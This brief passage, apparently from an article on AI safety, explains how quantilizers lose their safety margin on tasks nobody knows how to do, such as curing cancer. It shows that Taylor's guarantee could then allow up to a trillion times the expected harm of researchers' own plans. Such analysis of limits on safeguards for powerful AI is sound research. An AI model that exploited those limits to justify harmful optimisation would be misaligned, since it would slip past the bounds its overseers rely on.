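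The loss is much greater for a task that nobody knows how to do. Marklund and colleagues say the great promise of superintelligence lies in such tasks, such as curing cancer. If researchers would propose a working cure only once in a trillion plans, a quantilizer would need a *q* of about one in a trillion to have a good chance of choosing one. Taylor's guarantee would then allow up to a trillion times the expected harm of the researchers' own plans.
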